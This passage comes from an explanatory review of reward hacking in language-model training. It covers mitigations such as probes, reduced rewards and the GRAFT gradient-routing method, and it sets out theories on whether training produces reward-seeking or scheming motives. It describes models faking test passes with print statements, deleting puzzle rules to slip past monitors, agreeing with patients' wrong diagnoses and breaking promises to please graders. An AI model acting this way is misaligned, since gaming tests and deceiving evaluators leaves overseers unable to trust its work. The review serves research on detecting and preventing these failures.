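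Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors and either a better judge or screening. In a medical chat task that rewarded agreement with patients' mistaken diagnoses, these changes reduced that agreement to the level of models trained without the reward. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts to add detail, but the improved probe had little effect.

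Probes may be more reliable when they aren't used to train the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating and that probes can detect it in real time. If developers built such a probe into the reward, training would favour any change that weakened the signal.

### Reducing the reward for shortcuts

Wu and Tang built an internal signal into the reward. Their two small models had tried to cheat and failed, then tried to solve the problems honestly, and then gone back to cheating by replacing the tests' checks with print statements that could never fail. The models' honest attempts had rarely succeeded, so Wu and Tang wanted to make going back to cheating less rewarding.

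During training, they scored each attempt along the shortcut direction they had found in the models' internal activity and calculated z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded the average for its group. They left attempts with below-average scores alone and tried two changes to the rest:

additive: new reward = reward − 2z

multiplicative: new reward = reward × (1 − 2 / (1 + e^(−z)))

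Wu and Tang describe the multiplicative version as a discount, but at this strength it is much harsher. A program that passes the tests earns 3.5 points. If its shortcut score is one standard deviation above average, the additive version leaves it with 1.5 points, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles. The multiplicative version gives it −1.6. That difference may explain most of the gap in the results:

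| Model and method | Cheating | Programming problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phi-4-mini, no change | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no change | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, additive | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multiplicative | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang also tried removing the shortcut direction from the models' activity while the models wrote their training attempts. This left cheating at 72.3% and 53.4%, so changing the reward worked better.

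Because the reduction applies only to high scores, a model can't earn a bonus by pushing an already low score lower. But it can still avoid the reduction by bringing a high score down to the average, and one way to do that is to represent cheating differently. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training, with or without cheating. This is reassuring, but those models had no incentive to change it.

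### Confining what the model learns from cheating

Penalties, screening and reduced rewards all influence which behaviour training reinforces, so they favour cheats the monitor misses over those it catches. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), that avoids this by leaving the reward unchanged and controlling where in the model learning happens.

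The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to discard. The model attempts each task with both sets switched on. If the monitor flags an attempt, the update changes only the discard set, at twice the usual strength. Otherwise, the update changes both sets. Without the doubling, flagged cheating would be reinforced less than unflagged cheating, and the monitor would again act as part of the reward. After training, the researchers remove the discard set.

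Because the remaining parameters must then work on their own, the model also trains with the discard set switched off, ideally on tasks where it cannot cheat.

One test task illustrates the problem with penalties. A model earns 1 point for saying that a banana is yellow and 0.1 more for adding an unnecessary word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Under GRAFT, neither word had an advantage, and removing the discard set suppressed both.

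Ward and colleagues also gave Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, which had to return both a solution and the test that would check it. The monitor detected tests that accepted any solution but missed subtler cheats, such as deleting the rule that each number must appear exactly once.

| Version of the model | Cheating |
|---|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
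| After training with a penalty | About 26% |
| GRAFT, before removing the discard set | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after removing it | 1.6% |
| Same procedure, but every update changes both sets | About 22% |

The penalty eliminated the cheat that the monitor could recognize, but the model cheated by deleting the rule instead. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. After GRAFT, the model cheated less than before training, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher in a version that offered no way to cheat. The last row shows that removing parameters isn't enough unless flagged attempts trained only those parameters.

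GRAFT also stopped cheats that the monitor couldn't see, but the reason is less obvious. In the puzzle, the model was free to use the detectable cheat during training, so it had little to gain from finding another. This is at most part of the explanation, because in some of the smaller tasks the model used undetected cheats throughout. The discard set may also have learned a general tendency to cheat, leaving less for the kept set to learn. This would resemble inoculation prompting, which matched GRAFT when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for these explanations as limited.

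GRAFT can fail if the model comes to cheat on every attempt. No honest attempts are then left to reinforce, so removing the discard set leaves a model that has learned little. In one sorting task, a penalty for cheating led to slightly better honest performance than GRAFT did, because it made honest attempts worthwhile during training. Useful skills can also end up in the discard set, since unflagged attempts train both it and the part of the model that is kept.

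Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, acknowledge that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors. Each reinforcement learning task took a single reply, and the researchers chose tasks where penalties were known to fail. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. When told to cheat, this model never did, while the model without this training cheated roughly 30% of the time. However, this was one run on 99 test tasks, and it isn't always desirable for a model to ignore an instruction.

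A related experiment shows that a method can succeed in a small test for a reason other than the intended one. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* used directions in a model's internal activity instead of a monitor to decide where updates should go. In an easy environment, a direction based on the difference between vampires and werewolves stopped the cheating as well as a relevant direction did, while a random direction left it at 9.4%. The method's success there therefore did not depend on the direction representing cheating.

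*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes another approach, which doesn't need a monitor. It penalizes changes in how the model predicts the text of the prompt, but leaves the model's replies free to change. In three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, while ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%.

These methods may also differ in what knowledge they leave in the model. Correct rewards stopped Beigi and colleagues' model from cheating without removing its knowledge of the tests' flaws. GRAFT removes parameters that learned from cheating, so it might remove some of that knowledge, but nobody has tested this with questions like the ones Beigi and colleagues used.

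### What a low cheating rate can't show

If one company's model cheated in 1% of runs and another company's cheated in 50% of runs on the same tests, the difference would matter to anyone choosing between them. But we couldn't tell from these results which kind of feedback caused the difference, because the models would differ in much more than the feedback they received.

A low rate of cheating doesn't show why a model behaved well. The model may have learned to do the task as intended, learned that graders usually catch cheating, recognized the scenario as a test, or failed to find a way to cheat. Højmark and colleagues make the same general point about models that produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that it was in a benchmark, and that result is equally hard to interpret.

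Why a model obeys affects how it behaves when conditions change. If it obeys because it predicts it will be caught, it should cheat more when the expected penalty falls below the gain from cheating. Researchers could test this by teaching some copies of a model that the grader checks only the final result, and other copies that the grader inspects every step. A model whose goal was to do the task properly would behave the same in both cases.

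Developers could also look for the cause during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Developers could use it to check whether recorded cheating fell because honest work earned more reward or because the monitor no longer detected the cheating.

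## Does training on reward produce a desire for reward?

When textbooks on reinforcement learning say that an agent's job is to maximize reward, as they often do, they are describing what the training algorithm does. If they were describing what a trained agent wants, the racing boat, the coin agent and o3 would all have wanted the same thing. Researchers disagree about how often the trained system comes to have the same goal as the algorithm.

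### Reward as a builder of habits

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. His argument concerned policy-gradient training, in which reward changes the network only after it has acted. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network processes rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens patterns such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". The robot may later learn that pressing the button would also produce reward. But training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed, so this knowledge gives the robot no reason to press it.

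Turner disputes the argument that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who want to spread their genes, since it selected for reproductive success. Yet people want food, sex and company, and few care how many copies of their genes exist. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor for a cleaning robot.

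Another reply is based on theorems that guarantee some learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but the theorems assume the agent explores its options thoroughly. A robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so a practical agent may never try the actions from which it would learn to seek the button.

Turner's argument works best for a robot that starts with no concept of reward. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and test suites before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have internal representations of them for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this, and he now considers reward-driven systems more likely than he did in 2022.

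He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one, but his standard is demanding. The system would have to reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, and also interfere with the reward signal itself. A coding model that returns the expected answers to its tests doesn't meet this standard. A model that acts on beliefs about its grader in almost every task, and so is a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense, might not meet it either.

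### Why a capable system might aim at reward

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company that trains a very capable model on varied tasks, largely using human ratings. The model understands how its training works and what its evaluators get wrong. When they hold a false belief, it gets more reward by agreeing with them than by correcting them. Training therefore favours a model that works out what will score well and does that over one that is always honest. Cotra calls this behaviour "playing the training game".

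More careful evaluators would make fewer mistakes, but the model would still earn more reward by exploiting the remaining ones than by being honest. Even if the company eliminated every such opportunity, an honest model would earn only as much reward as one that does whatever maximizes reward.

This argument is about behaviour, and Cotra leaves the motive open. The model might want a high number in a data centre's records, want people to enter one, or want them to believe it has done well. She also finds it quite plausible that the model would want none of these things and have a jumble of other drives instead, as humans do. It would still play the training game if that served those drives.

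Carlsmith (2023) names the possible motives in *Scheming AIs*. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" wants reward for its own sake. A "schemer" tries to score well to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A "training saint" wants what the reward measures and doesn't think about the reward. Other models, like the coin agent, pursue something else that happened to score well. An episode here means the period over which training rewards an action's consequences, which may be longer than what developers call an episode.

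Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a scheming model, assuming the model is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat above human level. This estimate excludes models that want reward for its own sake, so it doesn't measure how often training on reward produces a desire for reward.

### One coding task under four motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats these possibilities as competing in a single selection process. It defines a motivation as a pattern in the system that favours actions expected to lead to some result. A motivation gains influence when the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it.

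They draw this as a graph of causes and effects. In their example, a coding model's actions affect how many tests its program passes and what score a reward model gives it. Those two results determine the reward. The reward determines how much training strengthens the patterns behind the action, and therefore how much influence those patterns will have after release. That influence affects what happens later, such as how much power the model gains.

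A motivation can do well in this process by aiming at reward, at something that causes reward or at something that later influence would help to bring about. Suppose a task has ten tests worth a point each, and a reward model adds up to 2 points for the written summary. One of the tests is wrong, and the reward model likes summaries that sound confident. The scores below are invented:

| What the model wants | What it does | Reward |
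|---|---|---:|
| What the developers intended | Writes a correct program and reports the faulty test | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Reward | Works out what the grader accepts, adds a special case for the faulty test and writes a confident summary | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Power in the long run | Does the same, because a high score will preserve its influence | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| To pass tests and to sound confident, as two separate drives | Does the same, without thinking about reward or the future | 10 + 2 = 12 |

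If these four attempts formed a group in GRPO, the honest one would have an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. The update would discourage the intended motive and reinforce the other three equally. The developers could fix this by repairing the test. They could also tell the model to pass every test, even incorrect ones, so that following instructions earned full reward, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting.

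Training may not keep favoring the other three motives equally over a long run. A model that wants power has to reason about why a high score is useful, which takes time and never changes what it does in training. That extra step might fade, leaving a model that wants reward for its own sake. A power-seeking model might also lose reward by mistaking a test for a real chance to seize power.

A weakness of separate drives is that a model may need a new one for each new kind of task, whereas a model that wants reward can work out what the grader accepts. But a few drives may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grader.

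Training reinforces some motives only while the model lacks certain abilities. A model that wants a high number in its log files will try to pass the tests if that is the only way to raise the number. If it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, it may stop trying to pass the tests, and training will then weaken the motive.

### Wanting reward, credit or release

A system might want reward, or it might want something else closely tied to whether it is selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses the term "fitness-seekers" for systems that want influence over the model's later behaviour, or something that leads almost directly to that influence. Such a system could want reward for the whole episode, reinforcement of its current action, or deployment by developers.

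Reward and reinforcement usually coincide in language models, because a single score at the end of the episode gives every action the same credit. They differ if training credits each action only with its own score, as MONA does, except that MONA also counts an overseer's approval. Suppose a quick first step earns 1 point, while a careful one earns nothing but allows the second step to earn 3. A system that wants reward for the episode takes the careful step, while one that wants credit for its current action takes the quick one.

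Developers could use what Carlsmith and others call an honest test to distinguish a model that wants reward from one that wants to be released. In a secure setting, they sincerely offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The model understands that they probably won't release it if it accepts. A model that wants reward on the episode should accept anyway, while one that wants to be released should refuse.

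A test that offers a model reward works only if the model believes the offer, and training the model to refuse may only teach it to distrust such offers. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep removing systems that openly pursue reward, they may end up with ones that want to be released and hide it. Those systems may be harder to deal with than ones whose reward-seeking shows up in tests.

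### When reward-seeking could take over

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to ask when training should favour reasoning about reward over ordinary skill at each task. It divides a system's attempts into those that involve such reasoning and those that don't:

expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, R is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the rest. Training can raise all three. The more often the system makes one kind of attempt, the faster training improves that kind.

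Suppose that reasoning about reward starts out rare but useful, with p = 0.01, R = 0.6 and L = 0.3. If training follows the gradient and all three quantities are equally easy to learn, the log-odds change at these rates:

log-odds of p: p(1 − p)(R − L) ≈ 0.003

log-odds of L: (1 − p)L(1 − L) ≈ 0.21

Ordinary skill improves about 70 times as fast, because almost every attempt exercises it. By the time L catches up with R, the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward has risen only from 1% to about 1.01%. After that, ordinary attempts earn more and the share falls, so an initial advantage is not enough for reward-seeking to win.

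The result can change when the system trains on many kinds of task at once. Suppose the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully from one task to another, while ordinary skills don't carry over at all. Every task then strengthens the same habit, but the system has to learn each skill separately. With the same invented numbers, reasoning about reward takes over at about 125 tasks. If the system initially reasons about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, the threshold is about 1,200 tasks.

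*Physics of RL* reports the same general pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to win. On a log-log plot, the boundary between where it wins and where it loses is roughly a straight line. The pattern also held in simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty and similarity. The author rescaled these simulations to make them comparable, so the slopes are meaningful but the numbers of environments are not.

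The prediction depends heavily on reward-seeking starting with an advantage and carrying over at least as well as ordinary skill. One reader objected that the model leaves out the effort of reasoning about reward, and that such reasoning may itself depend on ordinary skill. Knowing that a grader checks the final number does little to help a system that can't do the sum. But the author points out that reward-seeking becomes easier to reach if attempts that involve reasoning about reward also benefit from ordinary skill. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a language model. The author suggests building small models with a known advantage for reward-seeking, training them on one environment and then on several, and checking the results against the equations.

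### Starting tendencies and the number of possible goals

When two motives earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start tends to become dominant, because training strengthens it faster. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), by the research group Geodesic, demonstrates this with two motives that lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. In Moya and colleagues' simplest case, training likewise strengthened whichever was more common at the start, correct answers or cheating ones, faster than the other.

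Suppose one motive produces 10% of a system's attempts and another produces 5%. Attempts from either motive always succeed, and the rest fail. If training follows the gradient exactly, the ratio between the two motives grows from 2:1 to more than 20:1 by the time the system succeeds 99% of the time. A developer who looked only at the success rate would see the same curve whichever motive was ahead. When Geodesic simulated training on small random samples, even runs that started with an equal split ended with different mixes of the two motives.

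A system that starts out behaving well may stop doing so if bad behaviour earns more reward. In another of the group's examples, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. A system that rarely cheats at first learns to work honestly, then turns to cheating if training continues long enough. Starting tendencies matter most when the two behaviours earn nearly equal rewards or training stops early.

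Some experimental evidence supports this. In an experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, models that had read about cheating reasoned about reward far more often than other models did, although both groups later received the same rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris also think many current models never try some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, so they finish training without adopting them.

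Counting possible goals gives much weaker evidence. Countless long-term aims, such as making paperclips, would lead a model to seek high scores, but there are few ways of wanting reward itself, which might seem to make scheming more likely. *Summing up Scheming AIs section 5* points out that a similar count is the basis for expecting goals to have no time limit unless training gives them one.

Training doesn't pick goals at random from a list, so counting possible goals is informative only with some account of which solutions a network finds easily. One critic observed that the many possible pictures of llamas give no reason to expect an image generator to draw a llama internally, delete it and then draw what the user asked for. Carlsmith himself warns that counting arguments can neglect how strongly training selects, and guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs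 any benefit from having a simpler goal.

#### Systems that think about their own goals

Mallen concedes that the selection model leaves out reflection, a system's thinking about its own goals, and that reflection might turn out to be the main influence on those goals. Turner argued that reflection would protect a system from becoming a reward-seeker. A robot that wants clean floors can foresee that pressing its reward button would teach it to want something else, so it should leave the button alone.

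Redwood Research expects reflection to weaken an existing desire for reward. Wanting a high score now gives a system little reason to keep wanting one later, but any long-term aim it also has gives it a reason to preserve that aim. "Reward" may also mean little to a system once it controls its own reward process. Both arguments make a lasting desire for reward less likely, but one ends with a system that wants clean floors and the other with a system that may want power. Experiments on today's models can't test either argument.

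### What each account predicts

The accounts agree about simple game agents and diverge once a system can understand its grader:

| Case | Reward builds habits (Turner, 2022) | Capable systems play for reward (Cotra and Carlsmith) | Selection among motives (Mallen and Shlegeris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | A habit of circling | The same, since the boat knows nothing about training | A narrow drive is enough |
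| Coin agent | A habit of going right | The same | Both goals fit, and the starting tendency decides |
| Coding models | Tricks tied to familiar tasks | Knowledge of the grader guides the cheating | Separate tricks or a general motive, depending on how varied the tasks are |
| Grader test | Little response to beliefs about the grader | The model follows the grader | A response only if the winning motive involves the grader |

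The boat and the coin agent therefore can't settle the dispute, because they are evidence only against the claim that reinforcement learning produces a desire for reward by definition. Shah and colleagues' agent is a stronger counterexample, because it could observe its rewards and still kept following a partner that led it to lose points.

The coding models fit Turner's original account less well. Beigi and colleagues' model learned what its tests accepted before it began cheating, and removing the directions linked to that knowledge reduced the cheating. But the models that Redwood's researchers trained on many flawed graders often gave up in new environments after one exploit failed. A system with a general desire for reward and the ability to find another exploit should have kept trying. Their behaviour looks more like the result of several narrower drives, though poor judgement about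 what the grader would accept could also explain it.

Those models also offer a rough check on whether starting tendencies matter. Before the training, gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader over users in Højmark and colleagues' test, and Kimi K2.5 didn't. The gap between grader and users then grew far more in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5, as both toy models would predict. But this compares only two models, and the training may have worked better on gpt-oss-120b.

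The results for o3 are the hardest to explain by habits alone. Whether the late checkpoint broke its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted, but a habit of finishing tasks shouldn't depend on who wants them finished. Turner's revised view is consistent with this, since o3 knew about graders before reinforcement learning began. The result is still better evidence for a motive that involves the grader than for a collection of coding habits, at least in that run and on those tasks.

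The model's motive is harder to identify, because a desire for reward, release or long-term power could give it a reason to satisfy its grader. The late checkpoint satisfied its grader even when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Since the leadership presumably has a say in which models the company releases, this is slight evidence against a desire for release, but only if the model expected the leadership to find out.

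The promise-keeping test also doesn't meet Turner's standard, because breaking the promise both finished the task and pleased the grader. Developers could separate the two by truthfully telling the late checkpoint that it would get a high score for leaving a task unfinished, but that they wouldn't release a model that accepted this offer. If it accepted, that would be good evidence that it wanted reward. A refusal would be much harder to interpret, because models that wanted release, power or just a finished program would all refuse.
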